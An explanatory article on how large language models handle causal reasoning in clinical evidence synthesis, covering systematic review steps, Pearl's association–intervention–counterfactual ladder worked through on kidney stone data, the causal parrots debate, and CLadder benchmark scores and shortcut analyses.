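# Causal reasoning by large language models in clinical evidence synthesis, and what causal graphs add

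## How clinical evidence is combined and where language models come in

Clinical evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining studies to answer one clinical question, usually whether a treatment causes an outcome. Its standard form is the systematic review, for which reviewers write a protocol before they see any results. Most clinical guidelines are based on such reviews (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, 2026). *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that a review takes 67 weeks on average. Reviewers have begun to use language models for parts of the work.

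How much language models can help combine clinical evidence depends on what each step requires. For example, a reviewer might want to know whether exercise slows cognitive decline in people with dementia.

### From a question to a rating

The reviewer first splits the question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Exercise Interventions for Cognitive and Functional Outcomes in Dementia* (Lu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) covers people aged 65 or over with dementia or cognitive impairment, and compares a structured exercise programme with a control group without one. Its main outcome is cognition, with daily functioning and mood as fallbacks. It includes only randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to the exercise or control group by chance.

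Search and screening come next. Lu and colleagues searched three databases, most recently in December 2025, and found 2,481 records, or 1,398 after removing duplicates. They excluded 984 based on titles and abstracts, read the other 414 reports in full, and kept 22 trials with a total of 1,889 participants. Most of the reports excluded after full reading were not randomised trials or were only protocols for one, but 50 were excluded because they lacked the numbers needed to calculate an effect size.

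Data extraction means copying the same items from every trial: sessions per week, minutes per session, test scores before and after. Trials use different memory tests, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale. Lu and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = *J* × (mean change with exercise − mean change without) / standard deviation,

where *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. By convention 0.2 counts as a small effect. Where a trial did not report the change directly, they had to assume how closely a person's first and second scores correlate (they took 0.5, and tried 0.3 and 0.7 as a check). Extraction is also where people slip. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of extracted items contain errors, most of them minor.

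The reviewers then assess risk of bias, meaning how much a trial's design or conduct could have distorted its result. The usual tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, covers five domains: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. Lu and colleagues rated most of the trials in their review as "low risk" or "some concerns".

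Pooling takes a weighted average of the trial results. In a random-effects model, trial *i* gets the weight 1/(*v*ᵢ + τ²), where *v*ᵢ is the sampling variance of its result and τ² is the variance of the true effect across trials. A fixed-effect model sets τ² to zero, assuming that all the trials estimate the same effect. Lu and colleagues' fixed-effect estimate was 0.106 (95% confidence interval 0.015 to 0.197), which is statistically significant, while their random-effects estimate was 0.117 (−0.021 to 0.254), which is not. They gave priority to the random-effects estimate because the trials disagreed by more than chance would explain. Their τ² of 0.052 implies that the true effect in a new setting could lie between about −0.4 and 0.6.

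Finally, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence. Most use a scheme called GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high and observational evidence at low. Reviewers then mark it down for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies asked a somewhat different question), imprecision, or signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. An earlier review of the dementia question, *Exercise programs for people with dementia*, pooled nine trials with 409 participants, got a standardised difference of 0.43 (−0.05 to 0.92), and rated that evidence very low. The previous version, as HealthDay reported in *Exercise may improve cognition in dementia* (2013), had found a significant benefit of 0.55.

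So the answer has changed with the set of trials, and it could change again. *The Muscle–Brain Axis in Aging* summarises a 2018 trial by Sarah Lamb with 494 participants, in which the exercise group did slightly worse on a standard cognitive test than the group with usual care. Lu and colleagues' pool cannot include this trial, because the largest trial in the pool had 186 participants. Lamb's trial has about a quarter as many participants as all 22 pooled trials combined. The median programme also lasted only 16 weeks, which is short for testing whether exercise slows a disease that lasts for years. A small short-term benefit seems possible but unproven.

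### Why random assignment supports a causal claim

Suppose a memory clinic notices that patients who exercise lose less memory over a year than patients who do not. Exercise may be protecting them, or patients with milder dementia may find it easier to get to a class. Randomly assigning patients to exercise or not removes the second explanation, because nothing about a patient, measured or unmeasured, can influence the assignment. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, and statistical methods can put limits on how much chance is likely to affect the result.

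That protection ends once the groups are formed. If frail participants drop out of the exercise group, or if the person scoring the memory test knows who exercised, the distortion comes back. Four of the five RoB 2 domains deal with what happens after assignment.

An observational study records what people did without assigning treatments. It can still support a causal claim, but only under assumptions that researchers cannot fully check with the study's own data. The main one is that they accurately measured everything that influences both who exercises and how memory develops. They also need some exercisers and some non-exercisers among every kind of patient, and they must define "exercise" specifically enough to prescribe it.

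Whether to adjust for a variable depends on its causal role. A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome. In a study of exercise and memory loss, dementia severity is a confounder because severe dementia keeps people from exercising and also speeds up memory loss. A sound analysis therefore compares exercisers with non-exercisers whose dementia is similarly severe.

A mediator is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. For example, exercise may affect memory partly through BDNF, a protein that supports nerve cells. If so, an analyst who compared only people with equal BDNF levels would remove part of the effect the study set out to measure.

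A collider is a variable that two others cause, and adjusting for it creates a misleading association between them. For example, physical inactivity and memory loss both make admission to a nursing home more likely. A resident who is physically active was probably admitted for another reason, often memory loss. A study of residents alone can therefore find that physical activity is associated with worse memory, even if activity has no effect on memory.

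Severity, BDNF and admission may each correlate with both exercise and memory, so the correlations alone cannot show which role each variable plays. That knowledge has to come from outside the data. Researchers record it in a causal diagram, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), where each arrow represents a direct cause and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Here the arrows would include severity → exercise, severity → memory, exercise → BDNF → memory, and exercise → admission ← memory. Leaving out an arrow between two variables is also a claim, because it means that neither directly causes the other.

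### What language models and agents do in a review

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It answers a question with a likely continuation, based on patterns it learned in training. An agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to choose its next step. *Beyond Correlation* (Bazgir, Habibdoust Lafmajani and Zhang, 2025) lists retrieving literature, running analyses and proposing experiments as typical tasks for agents in biomedicine.

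In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds the document passages closest in meaning to the question and places them in the prompt before the model answers. The search therefore selects passages by topic. Ngo and Rahgozar (2026), who built an agent for the literature on exercise and dementia, point out in *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening* that such matching does not separate causal evidence from correlational findings or take account of study design.

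Review bodies are now testing these tools on live work. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, has started a trial called CESAR and chose two commercial tools for it, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, with five more in reserve. According to the protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, the trial compares the tools with human-only work on title and abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. It does not cover appraisal, pooling or certainty ratings. In September, Cochrane (2026) expected findings later that year.

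Guidance already covers the remaining steps. An international group maintains recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), with a new version in March 2026. The table gives the RAISE position as summarised in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* by Nested Knowledge, a company that sells review software and describes the summary as its own interpretation.

| Step | RAISE position on AI, per Nested Knowledge | What the step mostly needs |
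|---|---|---|
| Search | For scoping, or as a supplement to a conventional search | Reading |
| Screening | Usable if the reviewers validate it within the review | Reading, with some judgement of design |
| Data extraction | Usable with human review and testing in context | Reading |
| Risk-of-bias appraisal | A supplement to human appraisal; high risk of fabricated content | Causal judgement |
| Pooling | Language models not acceptable; rule-based statistical software acceptable | Calculation, and a judgement on what to combine |
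| Interpretation across studies | Not recommended | Causal judgement |

Agents appear mainly in the first row. RAISE accepts search agents such as Elicit and Undermind for getting a sense of the literature, but advises against using them in the formal search. Thomas and Hair give the reasoning behind the lower rows in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*: "Summarisation is not synthesis". They also note that the field has not agreed on how good a tool must be. Flemyng and colleagues (2025), writing for Cochrane and three partner organisations, ask authors to declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as one about a study's eligibility or the certainty of the evidence.

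The tools do well on the reading steps. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (2026) compared an AI-assisted workflow with published Cochrane reviews. The workflow's searches had an average recall of 95.0%, and its abstract screening kept 96.9% of the eligible studies. Extraction is harder to score because people also make errors, so a disagreement between AI-assisted and conventional extraction does not show which was wrong. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (2025), people checked what three older Claude models (2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) had extracted for six ongoing reviews, and the result agreed with conventional extraction on 77.2% of 9,341 items. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a two-year research programme in which experts supervised the AI, and reports accuracy of 98–100% and completeness of 85–98%.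 More was missing from studies with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. The missing non-significant findings are worrying because pooled results will overstate the benefit if they omit null results more often than positive ones.

### Reading and causal judgement

Some of what a reviewer needs is on the page. How many people took part and how many weeks the programme ran are matters of finding the right sentence. Other questions have no such sentence: whether the effect is real, for whom it holds, and by what route it works. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions of this sort on a ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual.)

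The two kinds of question can look alike. Ngo and Rahgozar's test questions include how many weeks one named exercise programme was evaluated for, and what duration of exercise is optimal for cognition. Both answers are numbers, but the second depends on comparing trials of different durations. That comparison is observational even when every trial is randomised, because nobody randomised participants between, say, a 12-week trial in one country and a 26-week trial in another, and the trials may also differ in severity of dementia, supervision and much else. Lu and colleagues ran that comparison and found that duration, session length and frequency explained essentially none of the variation in results.

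Questions about how a treatment works have the same weakness. *Effects of exercise on cognitive function in patients with depression* (2026) gives a GRADE rating for each link in a proposed chain. Certainty was moderate that exercise improves cognition, low that it affects the mediator, and very low that the mediator affects cognition. Exercise trials randomise exercise but not the mediator, so confounding can bias the estimate of that last link.

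Models have trouble with questions of this second kind even when someone else has found the studies. Polzak and colleagues gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with treatment, or whether the evidence was uncertain or insufficient. The best model in that May 2025 test, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time. Those models are now old, and the score alone does not explain the failures, which could have several causes with different remedies. The models may have lacked documents, since only 114 of the 329 articles came with their full text, and better retrieval would address that. They may have lacked causal structure, meaning a statement of which variables cause which, and a causal graph would supply it. They may have needed a calculation that a language model does unreliably in prose, and a program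 could compute the effect instead. Or they may have given a direction of effect where the reviewers had called the evidence uncertain, in which case the remedy is a model that can decline to conclude.

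## Association, intervention and counterfactual in one treatment comparison

The kind of question under review partly determines whether a reviewer needs another document, a causal diagram or a calculation. Pearl's ladder sorts such questions into three rungs. Association (rung 1) concerns how often an outcome occurs among people observed to have a treatment or trait. Intervention (rung 2) concerns how often it would occur if everyone received the treatment. A counterfactual (rung 3) concerns what would have happened to a case already observed, had something been different. In *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) use a headache as their example. Asking whether taking an aspirin will cure it is a rung 2 question, while asking whether the aspirin cured yesterday's headache is a rung 3 question.

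A single data set on kidney stone treatments can illustrate association, intervention and counterfactuals. In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) reported on 1,052 patients. Of these, 350 had open surgery and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture. This section leaves out the other patients, most of whom had shock-wave treatment. A treatment counted as a success if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reproduces the counts by stone size from the original tables.

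| Successes / patients | Small stones | Large stones | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81/87 (93.1%) | 192/263 (73.0%) | 273/350 (78.0%) |
| Percutaneous removal | 234/270 (86.7%) | 55/80 (68.8%) | 289/350 (82.6%) |

Surgery had the higher success rate for small stones and for large stones, but the lower rate overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Association: which patients did better

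An associational quantity is an ordinary conditional probability,

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*X*, *Y*) / P(*X*),

where *X* is the treatment and *Y* is success. Getting it from the table takes only counting. P(success | surgery) is 78.0% and P(success | percutaneous removal) is 82.6%, so percutaneous removal leads by 4.6 percentage points.

Both figures are correct, and for some purposes they are the right ones to use. A hospital manager can use the 78% to predict how many surgical patients will come back for more treatment, provided the mix of patients stays the same. But the figures don't show that percutaneous removal works better, because doctors did not assign the two treatments at random. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calculates that 24% of patients with small stones had surgery, against 77% of those with large stones, which were harder to clear with either treatment. As a result,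 three quarters of the surgical patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the percutaneous patients. As Bottou and colleagues explain, doctors knew the stone size and gave the less invasive treatment to the milder cases, which made it look more effective than it was.

The abstract of the 1986 paper includes the 78% and 83% figures but nothing about stone size. An AI agent could retrieve the abstract, quote its figures correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment.

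### Intervention: what if everyone had the same treatment

Pearl defines an intervention precisely using a structural causal model, in which each variable's value is a function of its direct causes and unexplained background factors. For the stone data, treatment is a function of stone size and whatever else influenced the surgeon, and success is a function of treatment, stone size and whatever else affects the result. The do-operator, do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. P(*Y* | do(*x*)) is the rate of *Y* in the same population under the altered model.

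Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to show the difference between seeing and doing, where *X* is their sum and *Y* is the first minus the second. If the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so P(*Y* = 0 | *X* = 2) is 1. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the report has no effect on the dice, so P(*Y* = 0 | do(*X* = 2)) is still 1/6, the chance of rolling a double.

A randomised trial carries out this replacement physically, since chance sets the treatment in place of the surgeon. The stone patients were not randomised, so the intervention rates have to come from a calculation. The usual one is back-door adjustment,

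P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *z*) P(*z*),

where the sum runs over the levels *z* of the confounder. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, which gives

surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83.3%

percutaneous removal: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 77.9%.

After adjustment, surgery leads by 5.4 points. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) applies the same weights and also ranks surgery first. Adjustment averages the results of both treatments over the same mix of small and large stones. The crude rates use the same formula with P(*z* | *X*) in place of P(*z*), so they average the results of surgery over a group in which 25% had small stones, and those of percutaneous removal over a group in which 77% did.

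The formula is valid if stone size is not an effect of the treatment and blocks every back-door path, meaning every path in the causal diagram that connects treatment to success and begins with an arrow into treatment. This means that, among patients in the same size class, the surgeon's choice must have been unrelated to how the patient would have fared under either treatment. As in other observational studies, both treatments must also occur in each size class, as they do here, and "open surgery" must mean something specific. *A First Course in Causal Inference* adds that one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's result.

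The counts cannot confirm the main assumption. The two size classes are coarse, so surgeons may have sent the largest stones within a class to open surgery, and the adjusted figures would then still understate how well it works. Surgeons may instead have kept frail patients away from open surgery, which would make it look better than it is. Bottou and colleagues warn that the real problem is unknown confounders.

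We also can't tell from the counts that stone size is a confounder. The numbers could be identical if the two columns divided patients by a mediator, such as bleeding during the procedure, and adjusting would then be a mistake. Whether to adjust depends on the causal diagram, and if the diagram is wrong, the answer will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

The adjusted difference is also subject to chance, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 12 points. Even if stone size were the only confounder, these data would not establish that surgery is better.

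### Counterfactual: did this patient need surgery?

Now take one of the 273 patients whose surgery succeeded. Would percutaneous removal have failed? Write *Y*ₛ for a patient's result with surgery and *Y*ₚ for the same patient's result with percutaneous removal. Every patient has both values, but nobody can observe more than one of them. The answer to the question is

P(*Y*ₚ = failure | *X* = surgery, *Y* = success).

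The part of the expression after the bar describes what actually happened, and the part before it describes what would have happened under the other treatment. The expression therefore combines two versions of events for the same patient, which an intervention rate never does. No experiment can sample from it directly, because the patient cannot go back and have the other treatment instead.

Suppose that a very large trial had confirmed the two intervention rates exactly. Both of these populations of 1,000 patients would fit its results.

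| Patients who would succeed | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| With either treatment | 779 | 612 |
| Only with surgery | 54 | 221 |
| Only with percutaneous removal | 0 | 167 |
| With neither | 167 | 0 |
| **Total with surgery** | **833** | **833** |
| **Total with percutaneous removal** | **779** | **779** |

In population A, choosing surgery over percutaneous removal helps 54 patients and harms none. In population B, it helps 221 and harms 167, for the same net gain of 54. A larger trial would not distinguish the two populations, because each patient would still receive only one treatment.

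Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, worked out how wide the range is. If *p*ₛ and *p*ₚ are the success rates under intervention, then

max(0, *p*ₛ − *p*ₚ) ≤ P(*Y*ₛ = success, *Y*ₚ = failure) ≤ min(*p*ₛ, 1 − *p*ₚ).

Surgery would succeed where percutaneous removal would fail in at least 83.3% − 77.9% = 5.4% of patients, because surgery's extra successes must come from this group. The group can be no larger than 100% − 77.9% = 22.1%, the share of patients for whom percutaneous removal would fail. The intervention rates alone do not give a narrower range. Adding the observed counts can narrow it in some data sets, but not in this one.

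That range describes all patients, not just those whose surgery succeeded. Given their stone sizes, about 256 of the 350 surgical patients would have succeeded with percutaneous removal and 94 would have failed. Surgery succeeded in 273. Between 17 and 94 of those 273 therefore needed surgery, meaning that percutaneous removal would have failed for them. Tian and Pearl's general formula gives the same limits, putting the probability that one of these 273 patients needed surgery between 6% and 34%. The range is 7% to 14% for a patient with a small stone and 6% to 43% for one with a large stone. All these limits treat the adjusted rates as exact, so allowing for sampling error would widen them.

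Each range would shrink to a single number if we assumed monotonicity, which here means that no patient would succeed with percutaneous removal but fail with surgery. That assumption rules out population B. The share of all patients who need surgery is then exactly 5.4%, and the probability that a patient who had surgery and succeeded needed it is 6.1%. Tian and Pearl also derive a partial check. Under monotonicity, the observed overall success rate, 80.3%, must lie between the two intervention rates. This holds here, but it also holds in population B, where the assumption is false. Monotonicity is easier to defend for a toxic exposure that protects nobody than for two procedures that reach the stone by different routes.

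### Why data from one rung do not settle the next

Moving from association to intervention required a causal diagram, and moving from there to a single counterfactual number required monotonicity. Such assumptions are normally needed, because data from a lower rung almost never determine the answers on a higher one, as Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their causal hierarchy theorem. Here, "almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from all the models with the same observed variables has zero probability of being an exception.

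A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this happens. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. In one possible world, the treatment does nothing. In another, a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment, but none of them receives it. Treating everyone in that world would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The observed frequencies are the same in both worlds, so only an intervention would distinguish them.

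Suppose instead that researchers find in a trial that the treatment makes no difference to the recovery rate, and that one patient took it and died. The treatment may do nothing for anyone, in which case this patient would have died anyway. Or half of all patients may recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated, in which case this patient would have lived without it. The observational and trial data are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether this patient would have lived without the treatment.

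*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) confirms that associations never determine all the facts about interventions without added assumptions, but that interventions do determine the counterfactuals in some special models. For instance, if everyone would recover with a treatment and nobody without it, both limits in Tian and Pearl's formula equal 100%.

The theorem concerns what data can establish without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not make causal inference impossible. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise write in *Causal Inference* that the field requires assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. The theorem also does not by itself confine a language model to rung 1, because the model's training text includes trial results and statements about causes.

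This limits what a causal diagram can contribute. With the right diagram, the stone counts are enough to estimate the intervention rates. But the same diagram leaves a range of 6% to 34% for the patient whose surgery succeeded, because populations A and B both fit it. A diagram shows which variables affect which, but not whether surgery helps a few patients and harms none, or helps many and harms nearly as many.

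### Finding the rung of a review sentence

Reviews move between association, intervention and counterfactual claims, sometimes within a paragraph. The examples below involve exercise, kidney stones and HbA1c, which measures average blood glucose over the past two to three months.

| Typical sentence | Rung | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers have higher HbA1c than non-smokers. | Association | Two groups as observed |
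| Surgery clears more stones than percutaneous removal. | Intervention | One population under two treatments |
| This patient's stone cleared because of the surgery. | Counterfactual | One patient's actual result and the result under the other treatment |
| Exercise improves memory by raising BDNF. | Counterfactual | Memory with exercise, and memory with exercise but with BDNF as it would have been without it |

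"Smoking is a risk factor for high HbA1c" could go in either of the first two rows. Some authors mean only that smokers tend to have higher values, which is enough for deciding whom to test. Others mean that smoking raises HbA1c, which has to be true to justify advising patients to stop smoking in order to lower it.

Grammar can mislead too. "Would stopping smoking lower this patient's HbA1c?" sounds counterfactual because of the "would" and because it concerns one person. It is interventional. Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, place a very similar question on rung 2. They describe a 61-year-old woman with an HbA1c of 8.2 and ask what change to expect in seven months if she quits. She has not yet quit or decided against it, so nothing already observed conflicts with the action. The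 quantity is

P(later HbA1c | do(quit), woman, aged 61, smoker, HbA1c now 8.2),

which is about patients like her, and a trial in such patients could estimate it. The details after "do(quit)" narrow the group without changing the rung. Narrowing can matter a great deal, though. In an example that Bareinboim and colleagues invented, giving a drug to everyone would cut survival from 40% to 25%. By their equations it would raise survival from 70% to 100% among patients with hypertension, because in that model only people whom the drug helps develop hypertension.

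The counterfactual question in Bhasuran and colleagues' set is whether her HbA1c would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked. She did smoke, and the 8.2 is partly a result of whatever smoking did to her, so no trial that starts today can observe her without that history. A doctor who asked what quitting would do for her in particular, rather than for patients like her, would also be on rung 3, because the question compares two futures for the same woman and she will live through only one of them.

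"Patients who stopped smoking lowered their HbA1c" mentions an action but is still associational, because the people who chose to stop may have changed their diet at the same time. "Losing weight would lower her HbA1c" is about an intervention, but it doesn't specify how she would lose the weight, and the effect may depend on the method. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes this point about body mass index, which people can reduce through diet, exercise or bariatric surgery.

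The sentence about BDNF belongs on the top rung because it involves a person exercising while having the BDNF level they would have had without exercise, a combination that no patient experiences. Researchers can estimate the average size of such an indirect effect, but only under strong assumptions about confounding. An easier, related question is how exercise compares with no exercise when everyone's BDNF is held at one fixed level. That is a question about intervention, and a trial could in principle answer it if experimenters could fix BDNF.

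Reviews also move from an interventional claim to a counterfactual one when they put a treatment effect into everyday terms. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the difference in success rates, which for the adjusted stone data is about 19. This means that treating 19 patients with surgery instead of percutaneous removal will produce one extra success on average, which is an interventional claim. "One patient in 19 benefits from surgery" is a counterfactual claim, and it follows only under monotonicity, the assumption that no patient would succeed with percutaneous removal but fail with surgery. Without that assumption, the share who benefit could be anything from 1 in 19 to more than 1 in 5.

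Lawsuits over harmful exposures raise the same issue. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a risk ratio above 2 as showing that an exposure more probably than not caused a claimant's disease. If there is no confounding, this inference is sound because the probability that the disease would not have occurred without the exposure is at least 1 − 1/(risk ratio), which is more than one half. A risk ratio of 2 or less, however, does not show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. With a ratio of 1.5, for example, that probability is at least one third, and without monotonicity it could be well above one half.

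## Reasoning from causal premises versus recalling patterns

A language model might report that open surgery clears more kidney stones than percutaneous removal because it has read that claim, or because it has adjusted the counts for stone size. Both methods give the same answer for a well-known treatment, but only the second works for a new trial whose results appear in no earlier text. Researchers disagree about how far models can reason this way.

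### The causal parrots argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models cannot reason causally and only repeat causal statements from their training text.

1. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data alone cannot settle what an intervention would do.
2. A language model learns by passively observing text, and it has no equations that represent how one thing produces another.
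3. More text and a larger model will therefore not be enough for causal inference.
4. Models nevertheless answer some causal questions correctly. They can do so because text contains causal statements, and a model can learn which statements go with which questions.
5. When a model succeeds, it is reciting causal knowledge that people wrote down.

The fourth step depends on what Zečević and colleagues call a "loop hole" in the theorem. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. Eating chocolate could produce laureates, or wealth could lead to both, and the figures fit either explanation. A sentence stating that wealth explains both would answer the question, and a model can learn that sentence from text like any other pattern. Because text also contains false causal statements, such a model would be right on some questions and wrong on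 others.

The last step is a conjecture, as Zečević and colleagues acknowledge. The second and third steps are also weaker than they look, because training text includes the results of randomised trials. Zečević and colleagues partly concede this, since they define a model as "causal" with respect to a question if it answers with the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from. A model that correctly recites a trial result therefore qualifies.

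Text also teaches methods. A student who learns back-door adjustment from a statistics textbook's explanation and worked examples can adjust for a confounder in a study that the textbook never mentions. The theorem does not rule out a model learning the same skill, because the causal diagram in the new problem supplies the assumptions that the theorem requires. But this shows only that a model could learn the method. Training might instead have produced a simpler habit that usually gives the right answer.

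Models do recall a lot. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested this with causal graphs that researchers have used since the 1990s. They gave a model such as GPT-4 only a graph's name and its list of variables, and asked for the arrows. The model reproduced every arrow in three small graphs, did much worse on larger ones, and scored zero on four graphs that experts had published more recently.

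A different method, which has the model build the graph step by step, scored 0.54 out of 1 on one of the new graphs, about Alzheimer's disease, and 0.93 on a well-known graph of similar size. The model had failed to reproduce the Alzheimer's graph from memory, so general medical knowledge can explain the 0.54 more easily than verbatim recall can. The Alzheimer's graph may also be harder to guess, because the five experts behind it disagreed substantially.

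### How CLadder builds a question

A test can separate reasoning from recall by describing an invented causal system and asking about it. The best-known such test is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains that CLadder's generator starts with a causal graph and a query on one of the three rungs. A program computes the correct answer, and the generator then turns the problem into English. Some versions use nonsense words or causal links that defy common sense.

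This made-up item has the same form:

- **Background:** In this world, only the causes listed here exist.
- **Graph:** Severity of dementia affects exercise and memory. Exercise affects memory.
- **Numbers:** Among patients with mild dementia, memory stays stable in 40% of those who do not exercise and 50% of those who do. Among patients with severe dementia, the figures are 20% and 35%. Of all patients, 40% have severe dementia.
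- **Question:** Will exercise increase the chance that memory stays stable?

Severity is a confounder, so the solver averages over it:

with exercise: 0.50 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 44%

without exercise: 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 32%.

The answer is yes. Every CLadder question has a yes-or-no answer, so guessing scores about 50%.

Early models did little better than that. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) reproduces the scores from 2023. GPT-3.5 got 52.2% overall. GPT-4 got 63.0% on association, 62.8% on intervention and 60.6% on counterfactuals, so its accuracy barely varied by rung. A prompt called CausalCoT told the model to extract the graph, classify the question and write it in symbols before answering. It raised GPT-4's association score to 83.4%, but intervention rose only to 67.5% and counterfactuals only to 62.1%.

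### High scores and possible shortcuts

Scores have since risen considerably. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder items and tested a range of models on them. With reasoning switched on, so that the model works through the problem at length before answering, GPT-5.2 scored 91.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% and GPT-5.5 94.7%. A model cannot recite the answer to a newly generated problem about an invented system, so these scores count against the simplest form of the parrots conjecture.

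Clarke and colleagues propose another explanation, that the models have learned patterns in the generated items. In many items about a treatment's average effect, comparing the first two percentages gives the answer. In the dementia item these are 40% and 50%, and the question asks about an increase, so the solver can answer yes without using the graph or the other numbers. The shortcut isn't valid in general, though CLadder's generator seldom produces cases where it fails. For example, if only 20% of severe patients kept a stable memory with exercise and 45% without it, exercise would lower the overall rate from 42% to 38%, but the shortcut would still give yes.

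To test how well shortcuts can predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, a few of the percentages, and whether words like "increase" appeared. It predicted 87% of the answers correctly without a causal graph. They also trained four small open models on published CLadder items. The models' accuracy started at 52% to 64%, and all four passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. Copies of CLadder have spread widely online, so the companies that build the leading models may well have trained on it unintentionally.

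A high CLadder score is therefore not enough to show causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues' own results by question type cast doubt on their further claim that shortcuts are the most likely explanation for the leading models' scores.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
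| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Indirect effect through a mediator | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Back-door adjustment (74 items) | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| **All ten types** | **86.8%** | **81.4%** | **94.7%** |

A deterministic counterfactual question asks what would have happened if one cause had been different, in a setting where each event follows with certainty from its causes. The random forest did no better than chance on these questions, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%. The shortcuts available to the forest therefore cannot explain GPT-5.5's score.

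Results on collider questions support the same conclusion. The answer depends only on whether the question asks if one variable affects another or if it does *not*, so the forest got every one right. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should also find these questions easy. But GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored only 69.7% on them and GPT-5.2 scored 58.6%, each model's lowest score on any question type.

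Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. This gain would be expected if the model were calculating, but the model could also be using the extra time to apply subtler patterns than the forest can detect.

### What happens when parts of the question are missing

Clarke and colleagues also tested five leading models after deleting the background, the graph or both from each item. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, so they conclude that the models largely ignore information that formal causal reasoning would need.

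But a solver can often guess the graph from the rest of the item. The dementia item gives results separately for mild and severe cases, followed by the share of all patients who have severe dementia. Back-door adjustment uses exactly these numbers. If severity were a mediator, the item would have to state how common severe dementia is with and without exercise. Someone who knows the methods could therefore reconstruct the missing graph, or at least choose the right formula.

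Next, Clarke and colleagues removed the first percentage, the second, or all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A few items don't need the numbers, but the collider questions among them are only 4% of the total and could add about two points. A more important reason may be that CLadder often fixes the direction of an effect in advance for each story, so a model without the numbers can guess from the subject matter.

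A model's guesses on items with missing information do not show how it answers complete ones. A better check is to keep the items complete and reverse the direction of the effects. CLadder includes a set of such items, on which GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.5%, compared with 94.2% on the ordinary set. It scored 95.2% on items that contradict common sense. The model was evidently not relying on its knowledge of the subject matter, although the shortcut of comparing the first two percentages given in an item would also have worked after the reversal.

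Another experiment removed one word or word fragment at a time and ran each version 100 times. In one item, cutting "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from 100% correct to almost 0%. On a nearly identical item, it started at 8%, and several deletions raised it to nearly 100%. A sound method of solving the problem would not produce these swings. However, GPT-5.2 apparently ran without reasoning here, and on this type of question it scores 74.9% without reasoning and 99.1% with it. The result is a good argument against asking a model to answer without reasoning.

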